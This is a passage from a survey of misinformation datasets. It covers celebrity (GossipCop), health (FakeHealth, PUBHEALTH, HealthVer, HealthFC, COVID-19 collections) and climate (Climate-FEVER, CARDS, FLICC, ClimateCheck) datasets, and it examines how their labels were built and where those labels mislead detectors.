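A detector could also guess the label from whether an article has an image. Nearly every real GossipCop article has one, compared with 31% of the fakes. Labeling every article with an image real and the rest fake would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for labeling every article real. The political half has no such gap. Anyone testing a text-and-image detector on the GossipCop half needs to rule out this clue first.

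### Finding the original stories and the tweets

GossipCop's articles did not link to the stories they debunked, so Shu and colleagues wrote a program to find those stories. Because GossipCop's headlines stated the correction, the program removed negative words from a headline such as "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report" and searched for what remained. If a headline contained a quotation, the program searched for the quoted words and the names of the people involved. It ran these searches on Google or the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

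This procedure can return the wrong article. Many publications repeat the same rumour, and some report it only to deny it, but whatever the search found would have been labelled fake. The political half is less affected because PolitiFact usually gives the address of the original page, and the program searched for a substitute only when that page was no longer available.

Shu and colleagues also used the headlines to search Twitter, and collected the tweets that spread each story along with replies, likes, retweets and user profiles. Twitter's rules prohibited republishing this material, so they released the tweet IDs and a program for downloading the tweets. The program works only while Twitter allows it and the tweets still exist.

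Based on Twitter replies, Shu and colleagues suggested that ordinary people may have trouble telling true entertainment news from false. In the political half, fake stories drew a larger share of negative replies and real stories drew a larger share of neutral ones, but they saw no clear difference in the entertainment half. The volunteers who read Celebrity were right nearly 80% of the time, which seems to contradict their suggestion. But the volunteers were asked to look for fakes, whereas a Twitter user may reply to a story without reading it or caring whether it is true.

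### Genuine gossip that language models distrust

Researchers still use the GossipCop half to test new models. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether language models wrongly flag genuine celebrity gossip as fake more often than genuine "hard" news about subjects such as politics and crime. The GossipCop half contains both, so Lai used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort the real articles by genre. Two people independently labelled a sample of 400 to check the sorting.

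Four models then classified the articles without being given any examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged gossip 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the gossip in the style of hard news changed little, so tone alone does not explain the gap. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that models sometimes treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as generally unreliable.

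Lai's comparison assumes that the real articles are true, but FakeNewsNet's creators trusted the publisher on this without checking. If the gossip contains more errors than the hard news, some of the extra flags may be correct. Such errors would not explain why only two of the four models showed the gap, since all four classified the same articles.

### What became of GossipCop

The entertainment journalist Michael Lewittes started GossipCop with Dan Abrams in 2009, and the site joined Abrams's network of websites. Poynter (2012) reported that GossipCop had 3 million visitors in February 2012, far more than the political fact-checkers.

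The digital media company Gateway Blend bought GossipCop in the third quarter of 2019, according to Smart Business Dealmakers. The company renamed itself Quillt in 2021 and, in its announcement, called GossipCop the only outlet in the world that fact-checked entertainment reporting. About two months later, in September 2021, GossipCop merged into another website, Suggest, which continued to debunk tabloid stories for a time.

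General fact-checkers still cover some celebrity rumours. One of them, Lead Stories, has an archive page titled *Entertainment in September 2023* (2023), and it has more recently debunked a claim that Tom Cruise mocked the husband of White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt at an awards ceremony. Because Lead Stories looks for false or misleading material that is spreading online, its checks would supply plenty of fake stories but few real ones. Anyone building a new celebrity dataset from them would face the same problem as Shu and colleagues, and would need to find genuine stories elsewhere and decide how carefully to check them.

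## Health news: expert scoring, claims matched to evidence, and the COVID-19 collections

Health has more misinformation datasets than politics or celebrity news, and their labels don't all come from one fact-checker, so "fake" has several meanings. In one dataset it means that reviewers thought a news story was poorly reported, in another that a research paper contradicts a claim, and in a third that an article came from a website with a bad reputation.

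### Ten questions about a health story

FakeHealth is the main dataset with labels based on expert scores. *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer* (Dai, Sun and Wang, 2020) introduced it, using reviews from HealthNewsReview.org, an American website that graded news about treatments, tests and other medical products. Health journalist Gary Schwitzer founded the site and took its criteria from Media Doctor Australia, a similar project at the University of Newcastle. Reviewers asked ten questions about each news story, paraphrased here from Schwitzer (2024):

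1. Does it discuss what the treatment or test costs?
2. Does it quantify the benefits?
3. Does it explain and quantify the harms?
4. Does it show a grasp of the quality of the evidence?
5. Does it avoid "disease-mongering", such as presenting baldness as an illness?
6. Does it use independent sources and identify conflicts of interest?
7. Does it compare the new approach with existing alternatives?
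8. Does it make clear whether the treatment is available yet?
9. Does it establish what is really new?
10. Does it go beyond the news release?

The site also reviewed news releases from universities, research centres and companies. For these, the reviewers replaced questions 6 and 10 with one about funding and conflicts of interest and one about sensational language.

At least two reviewers with health experience assessed each item, marking each criterion "satisfactory", "unsatisfactory" or "not applicable". The item's score, from 0 to 5 stars, rose in proportion to the number of criteria it met. Dai and colleagues labelled everything below three stars "fake" and the rest "real". The news stories became HealthStory, with 1,218 real and 472 fake items, and the news releases became HealthRelease, with 315 real and 291 fake. They left out reviews from before December 2009, when few people discussed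 news on Twitter.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a new drug shortened colds by a day in a trial of 400 people. The story describes the trial well, explains what is new about the drug and does not exaggerate the seriousness of colds. But it relies mostly on the manufacturer's news release, quotes no outside expert, and does not mention the price, side effects, other remedies or when the drug will be on sale. It meets four of the ten criteria and gets two stars, so it is labeled fake in HealthStory even though every sentence in it is true.

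### Poor reporting and falsehood

Misinformation includes misleading information, and a story can mislead by leaving things out. A reader who learns about a drug's benefits but not its harms may make a bad decision. Some low scores also reflect serious errors. Nieman Lab cites a one-star Guardian story headlined "Virtual reality to help detect early risk of Alzheimer's", which the reviewers called misleading because the researchers had not yet recruited any participants.

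However, FakeHealth gives this kind of error the same weight as a missing price, because the star rating counts all ten criteria equally. Schwitzer writes that he never considered them equally important. Stories failed the cost criterion most often, and Nieman Lab reports that less than a third of more than 2,600 stories discussed cost well enough. A FakeHealth label is therefore better evidence of incomplete reporting than of falsehood.

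The "fake" stories in FakeHealth also differ from what most people would call fake health news, such as the viral article that Dai and colleagues describe at the start of their paper, which claimed that ginger kills cancer 10,000 times more effectively than chemotherapy. HealthNewsReview mostly reviewed major American news media, so the "fake" stories come from the same publishers as the real ones. Stories from the Associated Press averaged 3.87 stars, and those from the health website WebMD averaged 2.82. The shared publishers make it harder for a detector to learn the label from a publisher's style, but a detector trained on these stories would see few claims of miracle cures.

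Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the labels are hard to predict from wording. A classifier based on word counts was 66.5% accurate on HealthStory, while always answering "real" would be right about 72% of the time. Their best method, which also used replies on Twitter, reached 76%. The word-count classifier worked better for some criteria, especially cost. It would correctly rank a story that met the cost criterion above one that did not about 85% of the time. Prices are easy to recognise, but judging whether a treatment is new requires knowledge of earlier treatments.

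The Health and Well Being dataset, from 2019, is divided more conventionally into 500 real and 500 fake articles. According to *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), the real ones came from outlets such as CNN, the Washington Post and the New Indian Express. The builders labelled articles using both the publisher's reputation and a manual check, which should catch some errors that labelling by publisher alone would miss. But a detector trained on the dataset can still learn the house style of a few outlets, as it can with ISOT.

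### PUBHEALTH: 141 ratings reduced to four

The claim dataset PUBHEALTH reuses HealthNewsReview's scores and adds claims from several other sources. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, collected 11,832 claims from articles dated between 1995 and May 2020. They reduced the sources' 141 different ratings to four.

| Source | True | Mixture | False | Unproven |
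|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fact-checking websites | 1,254 | 993 | 2,731 | 348 |
| HealthNewsReview | 819 | 745 | 839 | 0 |
| Associated Press and Reuters headlines | 4,103 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6,176 | 1,738 | 3,570 | 348 |

These totals are the sums of the figures for each website. Kotonya and Toni's table has lower totals for "mixture" and "unproven", so its totals do not add up to 11,832. In the dataset, 52% of the claims are labelled true, although Kotonya and Toni write that most are false, and Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) repeat this in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*.

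Two thirds of the "true" labels were assigned by source. Kotonya and Toni assumed that Associated Press and Reuters headlines were accurate and labelled nearly all of them true, leaving out corrections, interviews and a few other types. One headline labelled true is "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths". As with ISOT, a detector could classify all 4,103 of these headlines correctly just by recognising the style of a news agency.

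The HealthNewsReview items in PUBHEALTH have the same problem as FakeHealth. PUBHEALTH labels stories with up to two stars "false", three stars "mixture", and four or five stars "true", whereas FakeHealth counts a three-star story as "real". For example, PUBHEALTH labels the claim "FDA allows marketing of cooling cap to reduce hair loss during chemotherapy" as "mixture". The FDA, the American drug regulator, did allow this in December 2015, so the label probably reflects a three-star review of the reporting. PUBHEALTH also repeats a mistake from LIAR by counting PolitiFact's "full flop", a rating for a politician who changed position, as false.

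Each claim comes with the text of the article that checked or reported it. A program that uses this text as evidence is often given a journalist's conclusion, as with the justifications in LIAR-PLUS. Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2023) note in *HealthFC* that many of the claims are headlines that do not make a single factual statement. *PubHealthTab* (Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl, 2022) pairs public health claims with tables from websites, because fact-checkers often consult tables as well as text. The paper's best model had an F1 score of 0.73.

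### Matching a claim to research

Other datasets, including HealthVer, use research papers as evidence. Sarrouti and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine built HealthVer from 80 common questions about COVID-19. They processed the question "What is the origin of COVID-19?" in four steps.

1. **Find claims.** They searched for the question on Bing and extracted claims from the top 40 results. One claim was that the virus may have come from bats or pangolins, another that Wuhan in China had the first known cases, and a third that "COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The last one came from a news item about scientists who condemned that theory.
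2. **Find research.** A search program looked for relevant papers in CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus research. A language model then re-ranked the first 1,000 results, and the team kept the top ten.
3. **Select a passage.** Annotators read the papers' abstracts and picked out up to four statements from each that bore on the claim. One statement was that bats or pangolins "might be the original hosts", according to comparisons of the virus's genome.
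4. **Label the pair.** The annotators decided that this passage supported the bat claim, refuted the claim that the virus had no natural origin, and was neutral on the claim about Wuhan.

A label therefore describes how one passage relates to one claim. "Neutral" means only that this passage does not mention where the first known cases were, not that anyone doubts the location. "Refutes" is a strong word for a passage about what "might be" the case. The passage counts against the third claim but does not settle the question.

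HealthVer has 1,855 claims and 738 passages, which form 14,330 pairs. The team labelled 603 of the pairs a second time and got a kappa of 0.76, so the annotators mostly agreed.

The studies themselves can have conflicting results. For the claim "Vitamin D Lowers Your Risk of COVID-19", the annotators found one passage that refuted it and one that supported it. The refuting passage described a comparison of 51 countries that found no correlation between vitamin D levels and rates of recovery or death. The supporting passage described a study of individual patients, in which the predicted infection rates were 21.6% for people likely to be deficient in vitamin D and 12.2% for the others. Neither passage settles the claim. The first concerns outcomes for people who are already ill, and the second shows a correlation, which may exist because people with low vitamin D differ in other ways.

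Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) also labelled claim-evidence pairs in SciFact, an earlier dataset with 1,409 scientific claims. They write in *Fact or Fiction* that deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would require a systematic review by a team of experts. When they tried their program on new claims about COVID-19, it found papers on both sides of whether the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir help patients. Anyone training an ordinary real-or-fake detector on such pairs has to reduce this kind of disagreement to a single label or leave the claim out.

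### Where the refuted claims come from

In several of these datasets, the researchers invented the refuted claims. Wadden and colleagues had annotators write claims based on sentences in which one research paper cites another. Citations usually describe the cited paper correctly, so this produced hardly any false claims, and an expert in natural language processing rewrote some of the claims to mean the opposite.

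The expert avoided obvious words such as "not", and this seems to have worked. A model that saw only the claims chose the right one of three labels 44.5% of the time, compared with 41% for always answering "supports". But a reversed statement about fat production in cells is very different from the health misinformation that people share. Wadden and colleagues describe their aim as helping researchers, not countering disinformation.

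*Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to news. The team collected paragraphs that cited coronavirus research from outlets such as the New York Times and the BBC. Annotators copied claims from the paragraphs or wrote their own, then wrote an opposite version of each. For example, "Cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks" became "Cloth masks are just as effective at preventing infection as medical masks". Annotators were told to avoid "not" and "no", but among the claims they wrote themselves, these words appear in 32% of the refuted ones and 10% of the supported ones. A detector could exploit this difference, although Wang and colleagues found no clear pattern of refuted claims being easier to check.

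Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) built *COVID-Fact* from real claims posted on Reddit and false ones generated by a program. They began with 22,646 posts from r/COVID19, a strictly moderated forum where every post has to link to a source, and kept the titles that were complete statements and had trustworthy sources. This left 1,296 supported claims. To generate the refuted claims, they used a language model to identify the most important words in each title, a second model to suggest replacements, and a third to score how strongly each new sentence contradicted the original. For instance, "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" became "Oxford vaccine inhibits immune response".

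The contradiction score is the weak point. At the threshold Saakyan and colleagues chose, about 76% of the accepted sentences contradicted the original in a test with crowd workers. One of their examples changes "rare allergic reactions" to "systemic allergic reactions", but a reaction can be both rare and systemic. Others replace "people" with "mice" or the FDA with the World Health Organization (WHO). These claims may be false, but they do not resemble the rumours that circulated during the pandemic. The generated claims outnumber the supported ones by more than two to one.

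### Three meanings of "not enough information"

HealthFC consists of 750 fact-checks by Medizin Transparent, a German-language website run by the Austrian branch of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The team usually starts with a reader's question, such as whether regular vitamin C prevents colds, so the claims are not invented for the dataset. The team searches several research databases, preferring systematic reviews to single studies, and at least two people assess the quality of what it finds. An author then writes up the result, and a medical professional checks it. The team concluded that regular vitamin C does not prevent colds and that melatonin may help with jet lag.

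Vladika and colleagues converted the verdicts into 202 "supported", 125 "refuted" and 423 "not enough information" labels. More than half of the questions had no reliable answer, because the team found either no relevant studies or only poor ones. The supported and refuted claims also have a grade for the strength of the evidence, and most grades are low.

The same label has a different meaning in Check-COVID. Wang and colleagues created "not enough information" examples by pairing a claim with a sentence from the relevant abstract that the annotators had not chosen as evidence, so another sentence in the same abstract may settle the claim. The label describes the state of the medical evidence in HealthFC, but only the chosen sentence in Check-COVID. Merging the two datasets would teach a detector to give well-studied and unstudied claims the same label.

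| Dataset | Size | How the refuted claims arose | Meaning of the third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 1,409 claims | An expert reversed true claims | The cited abstract does not settle the claim |
| HealthVer | 14,330 pairs | They appeared in search results | This passage does not settle the claim |
| COVID-Fact | 4,086 claims | A program replaced words in true claims | No third label |
| Check-COVID | 1,504 claims | Annotators reversed true claims | The researchers chose an unhelpful sentence |
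| HealthFC | 750 claims | Readers asked, or the news reported them | Research has not settled the question |

### Collections from the pandemic

The largest group of health datasets contains COVID-19 news and social media posts, mostly from 2020. Unlike the evidence-matching datasets, these contain mostly material that people actually published, and most get their labels from fact-checkers or the reputation of the source.

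| Dataset | Date of material | Size | Language | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | December 2019 to September 2020 | 4,251 articles and claims, 926 posts | English | Fact-checkers for most fake items, trusted health sources for most true ones |
| ReCOVery | January to May 2020 | 2,029 articles | English | Publisher's reputation |
| MM-COVID | 2020 | About 11,000 items | Six languages | Fact-checkers for fake items, official sources for real ones |
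| FakeCovid | 2020 | 5,182 articles | 40 languages | Fact-checkers |
| "Infodemic" dataset | 2020 | About 10,700 posts | English | Fact-checkers for fake items, official sources for real ones |
| ANTi-Vax | 2020 to 2021 | 15,073 tweets | English | Manual labels, checked by medical experts |

*CoAID* (Cui and Lee, 2020) takes its 3,565 true articles from nine sources, including the WHO, the Mayo Clinic and WebMD, and its 204 fake ones from lists on fact-checking websites. FakeCovid has more false items than true ones because fact-checkers mostly examine things they suspect are false. The labelling rules also differ a lot between datasets. CoAID treats WebMD as a trusted source, but WebMD's stories averaged less than three stars on HealthNewsReview, so many of them count as fake in FakeHealth.

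CoAID has only 28 fake claims, against 454 true ones, and some of the true ones are denials, such as "5G mobile networks DO NOT spread COVID-19". A detector could learn that "not" indicates truth. Articles in the Celebrity dataset were replaced to avoid the same clue. Thibault and colleagues flagged both CoAID and MM-COVID for keywords that give away the label. For social media posts, CoAID's text is the title of the fact-check about the post, so a detector trained on it learns how fact-checkers write headlines.

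CoAID also exists in several versions because Cui and Lee kept adding to it. *Mega-COV* (2020) describes a version with 3,235 articles and claims, collected up to July 2020, while *Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (2024) lists one with 5,216. Two papers that report results on CoAID may therefore have used different data.

*ReCOVery* (Zhou, Mulay and colleagues, 2020) labels articles entirely by their publisher. Zhou and colleagues chose 22 reliable and 38 unreliable sites from about 2,000 news sites, using ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. NewsGuard scores sites from 0 to 100 and usually treats 60 as the boundary, but Zhou and colleagues required more than 90 for a reliable site and less than 30 for an unreliable one, and left out the sites in between. This should reduce the number of wrong labels, but it also makes the task easier than in practice, where many articles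 come from sites of middling quality. Only 22 of NewsGuard's 100 points are for not repeatedly publishing false content, while others are for practices such as labelling advertisements and disclosing who owns the site.

*MMCoVaR* (2021) used publisher ratings in a similar way for news about COVID-19 vaccines. ANTi-Vax covers the same subject with labels for 15,073 individual tweets, about one in a thousand of the more than 15 million collected.

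Most of the multilingual datasets include little evidence. *CoVERT* (2022), which introduced a set of fact-checked tweets, notes that FakeCovid does not include evidence for its verdicts. A researcher who suspects a label is wrong has to go back to the original fact-check, if it is still online.

### Newer datasets on vaccines, cancer and HIV

More recent datasets cover more than the first year of the pandemic. Med-MMHL, released in 2023, covers a range of diseases and includes text written by language models as well as by people. A detector trained only on the older datasets is trained on very little machine-written misinformation, apart from the single-word changes in COVID-Fact.

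*WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) introduced a dataset of 950 WhatsApp messages about vaccines, about 30% of them misinformation. Four medical professionals labelled the messages. They practised on two rounds of 50 and then on 300 more, and the guidelines became more precise as disagreements came up. After these rounds, their agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. This is lower than the 0.76 for HealthVer, but HealthVer's annotators had the relevant passage in front of them, while the medical professionals had to decide what counted as misinformation.

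Two projects from 2026 used language models to find suitable posts on Reddit, because misinformation is rare in most discussions and experts would otherwise spend their time reading harmless posts. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which is about cancer, used several models to search for likely misinformation, then selected 200 posts the models agreed were misinformation and 200 they agreed were not. Two experts in cancer care labelled all 400, and an oncologist settled their disagreements. The labels should be good, but the selection leaves out the posts on which the models disagreed. Those are probably the hardest ones, so a detector may score better on this dataset than on ordinary cancer discussions.

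CounterHealth, the dataset in *Ask or Answer* (2026), has 769 misinformation posts about COVID-19, influenza and HIV. Five annotators with backgrounds in information science found the first 330 in a sample of 1,000 posts. A classifier trained on that sample found 831 more candidates, and a language model and human reviewers reduced the total to 769. The final set contains only misinformation, so anyone training a detector on it has to find accurate posts elsewhere.

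Other health topics mostly appear within broader collections. Nutrition and dietary supplements are the most common subjects in HealthFC. Mental health is one of many subjects in PUBHEALTH, but none of these datasets is devoted to it, or to pregnancy, diabetes or heart disease. News articles are scarcer than posts and short claims. Few datasets other than FakeHealth and the Health and Well Being dataset offer articles about health in general.

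### What expert labels cost

Cost may partly explain why there are so few expert-scored datasets. At its peak, HealthNewsReview spent $800,000 a year and published about a dozen reviews a week, according to Schwitzer. If both figures apply to the same year, each review cost roughly $1,300, although the money also paid for the site's other work. At that rate, the 2,296 items in FakeHealth would have cost about $3 million. Dai and colleagues got the labels for free because the site had already published them. HealthNewsReview stopped publishing new reviews daily at the end of 2018 and went offline in 2022, partly for lack of money, so nobody can extend FakeHealth in the same way.

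Medizin Transparent is slow for similar reasons. It never completed more than 105 checks in a year, and the 750 claims in HealthFC took more than a decade of work. HealthVer's annotators spent less than a minute on each pair, or under 240 hours on the whole dataset. A minute is enough to see whether a passage agrees with a claim, but not to judge the quality of the study behind the passage. Labelling by publisher takes even less work, since Zhou and colleagues needed ratings for only 60 websites to label 2,029 articles.

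### When the science changes

Even a careful label can become wrong. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) notes that new research can make earlier evidence obsolete. This is less of a problem for claims about past events, such as how a senator voted in 2012. During the pandemic, a label could become wrong within months. The claim "There is no vaccine for COVID-19" was true when Cui and Lee first described CoAID in May 2020, but false by the end of the year.

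Official advice changed as well. "COVID-19 is airborne" was one of the ten most common claims Cui and Lee counted on Twitter. The WHO, one of their sources for labelling claims, told the public in March 2020 that the disease was not airborne, but later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. Any dataset that followed the earlier statement would label a correct claim as fake, and a detector trained on it would learn the mistake.

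Medizin Transparent periodically rechecks its articles and changes the verdicts when necessary. HealthFC is a fixed copy of those verdicts, so Vladika and colleagues advise users to treat it as a record of what was known at the end of 2022. Its grades for the strength of the evidence help show which verdicts are more likely to be out of date, because a verdict based on a few weak studies is more likely to change than one based on many good ones.

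Most of the other datasets have no such grade, and some omit information about time that their sources provided. The fact-checking websites behind PUBHEALTH had ratings such as "outdated" for claims that had once been accurate. Kotonya and Toni merged these ratings into "mixture", which also covers claims that were partly wrong from the start.

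## Environmental news: climate claims and little else

Almost all the labelled data on environmental misinformation is about climate change, and most of it consists of sentences, paragraphs or tweets. Only some of the labels indicate whether a text is true. Others identify the argument in a text against climate science or climate policy, or the fallacy in its reasoning, and a text can contain either without including a false statement.

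### Climate-FEVER: claims from the web, evidence from Wikipedia

The main dataset with truth labels is Climate-FEVER. Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) built it in *CLIMATE-FEVER* by adapting the method of FEVER, a large dataset of claims that annotators made up and checked against Wikipedia. FEVER's claims are short and simple, such as "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming," while claims on the web are messier. For example, the team found a single claim that the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, is misleading humanity about sea levels and also that the sun will drive a cooling period.

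To build Climate-FEVER, the team searched Google for climate keywords and collected more than 3,000 claims, half from scientifically informed sources and half from sources that doubt or deny climate change. Climate scientists then voted on whether each claim was verifiable, meaning that it was a single clear sentence and that evidence could make a reader more or less sure of it. For example, the claim that "unprecedented" climate change had raised the sea level at Sydney Harbour by 0.0 cm failed because it contradicts itself. The scientists agreed that 1,535 claims were verifiable. This screening seems to have worked, because Climate-FEVER is one of the few claim datasets that passed both of Thibault and colleagues' main checks, one for keywords that give away the label and one for claims that nobody could verify.

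A program then chose the evidence for each claim in three steps.

1. It found the ten Wikipedia articles that best matched the people, places and things named in the claim.
2. It picked the 100 sentences from those articles that were closest to the claim in meaning.
3. A second model ranked these sentences by relevance, and the program kept the top five.

The dataset's 7,675 items are therefore claim-evidence pairs, not distinct claims. The paper mistakenly describes dividing the work into ten slices of 770 claims, with fewer in the last, which would total nearly 7,700 claims. Each full slice must have had 770 pairs, covering 154 claims.

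### From votes to a label

Annotators marked each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. The majority vote set the sentence's label, and a tie counted as "not enough information". The five sentence labels then determined the claim's label.

| Results for the five sentences | Label of the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports, none refutes | Supported | 655 |
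| At least one refutes, none supports | Refuted | 253 |
| At least one supports and at least one refutes | Disputed | 153 |
| None supports or refutes | Not enough information | 474 |

One of the claims is "Droughts and floods have not changed since we've been using fossil fuels". The annotators decided that a sentence about deforestation and forest fires did not give enough information. They counted a sentence about research that found little change in drought over 60 years as support. They counted the other three as refuting the claim, although one mentions only that there "may have been changes" in floods and droughts and that these are hard to identify. Because the annotators found both support and refutation, the label is "disputed". *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) describes the label as a majority vote over the five sentences, which would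 have made this claim "refuted". Diggelmann and colleagues' rule and examples show that the label is not decided by majority vote.

Under this rule, a single evidence sentence can also decide the label. Another claim is that polar ice "modestly receded for several years" from 2005. Four of its five evidence sentences do not give enough information to judge it, and the fifth is little more than a title, "Continued Sea Ice Decline in 2005". The only annotator who voted on the fifth marked it as refuting the claim, though it looks more like support. The claim that "more than 100 per cent" of the past century's warming is due to people is labelled "supported" because of sentences that attribute most of the warming to people.

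Climate-FEVER's annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which has much the same scale as kappa, was 0.334 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.52 between slices of the data. The team wanted five votes on each claim-evidence pair but got 2.4 on average. HealthVer's annotators agreed much more often on a similar task, but they had picked out the relevant passages themselves, whereas Climate-FEVER's annotators judged whatever evidence a program found.

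### CARDS: labelling the argument

CARDS (Computer-Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism) classifies arguments made by opponents of climate science and policy. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) collected 255,449 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs for *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*. They sorted the arguments into five categories, which they divided into 27 narrower claims and then 49 sub-claims.

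| Category | Example of a narrower claim | Accuracy of the human coders | F1 score of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | Ice is not melting | 95% | 0.86 |
| Humans are not causing it | It is a natural cycle | 96% | 0.85 |
| The impacts are not bad | Carbon dioxide is not a pollutant | 97% | 0.91 |
| Solutions will not work | Climate policies are harmful | 97% | 0.74 |
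| Climate science or the climate movement is unreliable | Climate models are unreliable | 86% | 0.78 |
| No contrarian claim | | 50% | 0.93 |

Sixty undergraduates tried the task first, but agreement was low (average kappa 0.19). The team then recruited 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website about climate myths. At least three of them read each paragraph without knowing who wrote it. The accuracy figures in the table come from 120 paragraphs that the team had labelled in advance. The volunteers were good at classifying contrarian claims, but they mislabelled half of the paragraphs that contained none. A majority vote removes some of these mistakes, and the team corrected clear errors in the test set by hand.

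The detector combined RoBERTa with a word-based logistic regression. Its macro F1 on the corrected test set was 0.79 across the narrower claims, and its weakest result was 0.59, for the claim that climate policies are ineffective.

Coan and colleagues chose not to assess whether the claims were true. They consider most claims in the first three categories misinformation because the reasoning is faulty. But "the weather is cold today" may be accurate, and it is contrarian only when used as a reason to reject global warming. A few entries are mainstream opinions, such as the view that carbon capture is unproven. The labels also don't identify false claims from the other side of the debate. The correct CARDS label for a statement that the Arctic had lost all its ice by 2015 would be "no contrarian claim". A researcher who treats CARDS labels as "real" and "fake" would therefore train a detector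 to recognise one side of an argument.

A revised version, from Coan, Malla and colleagues' *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026), covers speeches in the US Congress. It separates attacks on climate policy from arguments for fossil fuels, and attacks on science from attacks on scientists. The test set has 2,151 paragraphs. Agreement among the student coders was low (alpha 0.501), so an expert settled the 510 disagreements. A small language model that Coan and colleagues fine-tuned reached an F1 score of 0.852, but they warn that such a model cannot detect misinformation on its own and treat its counts as an upper limit on the amount of misinformation in Congress. Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make a contrarian claim, so a detector trained on these speeches could learn to recognise the speaker's party, as with PolitiFact's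 ratings.

### FLICC: labelling the fallacy

*Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (Zanartu, Cook and colleagues, 2024) labels 2,509 texts by the flaw in their reasoning. The categories come from FLICC, a list of science denial techniques whose initials stand for fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories.

| Fallacy | What the text does | Texts | F1 score |
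|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem | Attacks people instead of their arguments | 368 | 0.79 |
| Anecdote | Treats an isolated example as proof | 237 | 0.90 |
| Cherry picking | Selects data that fit and ignores the rest | 309 | 0.77 |
| Conspiracy theory | Alleges a secret plan | 215 | 0.80 |
| Fake experts | Presents unqualified people as authorities | 63 | 1.00 |
| False choice | Offers two options when there are others | 68 | 0.67 |
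| False equivalence | Equates things that differ in important ways | 74 | 0.43 |
| Impossible expectations | Demands an unrealistic standard | 202 | 0.77 |
| Misrepresentation | Distorts a situation or an opponent's position | 211 | 0.68 |
| Oversimplification | Simplifies until the conclusion is wrong | 199 | 0.74 |
| Single cause | Assumes one cause when there may be several | 315 | 0.72 |
| Slothful induction | Ignores relevant evidence | 248 | 0.53 |

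The team broke difficult texts down into premises and a conclusion to find the fallacy. One example was the question of how there can be global warming when some southern districts "woke up to negative 10 degrees this morning". The stated premise is that the weather is cold, and the conclusion is that the planet is not warming. The argument also needs the unstated premise that cold days would not occur on a warming planet. The team labelled it "anecdote". A fact-checker might find that the temperature is correct, so labelling the reasoning can identify flaws that labelling only the truth of claims would miss.

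The best detector, a version of DeBERTa, had a macro F1 of 0.73. Its perfect score for fake experts is based on only seven test texts. It often got slothful induction wrong, which is hard to tell apart from cherry picking and can't be recognized without knowing what evidence the text leaves out.

FLICC has no label for sound reasoning. A detector trained on it assigns one of the 12 fallacies to every text, even a correct one, so it is useful only on texts already identified as misinformation. Some of FLICC's texts also come from CARDS, so anyone who trains on one dataset and tests on the other should first remove the duplicates.

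### Reviews by climate scientists

Climate Feedback is a website where scientists review claims from public figures and news articles and explain each verdict. HealthFC's verdicts also come from specialists. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* found that the site was used almost exclusively to refute claims, so the vast majority of the collected claims were labelled "incorrect" or "partially incorrect". Someone building a real-or-fake dataset from them would need accurate claims from another source, as with GossipCop.

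*Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) takes segments with and without labelled fallacies from the same 92 climate articles, which Climate Feedback's scientists had reviewed. The researchers labelled 778 segments, mostly of one to three sentences, and used the scientists' comments to find and classify the fallacies in 477 of them. The other 301 have no labelled fallacy, but a scientist did not necessarily confirm every statement in them.

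### ClimateCheck: claims matched to research papers

ClimateCheck, like HealthVer, uses research papers as evidence. It began in 2025 as a competition to write programs that find papers relevant to a claim and decide whether each one supports it. According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), the dataset had 435 claims and 394,269 publications to search. The organisers took the claims from existing resources and used versions reworded as tweets, each making a single assertion. These look like social media posts, but a detector trained on them would not learn how people actually phrase such claims online.

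*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev et al., 2026) added 523 claims, for a total of 958 claims and 4,927 claim-abstract pairs. Of these pairs, 44% are labelled "supports", 15% "refutes" and 42% "not enough information". The kappa for the training set is 0.73, so the labels are probably more consistent than Climate-FEVER's. Individual claims have no overall verdict, so a researcher who wants one has to decide how to combine the labels of each claim's pairs.

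Four annotators also gave each claim one or more CARDS labels, and 71.5% of the claims got the label for no disinformation. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.70 for the five main categories and 0.65 for the narrower ones. Because the claims had both kinds of label, Abu Ahmad and colleagues could test which arguments programs can refute using research papers. The two programs they compared did best on claims that the impacts of climate change are not bad, and worst on claims that solutions will not work or that climate science is unreliable. Arguments about solutions often involve economics or values, and abstracts are weak evidence to someone who already distrusts the scientists who wrote them.

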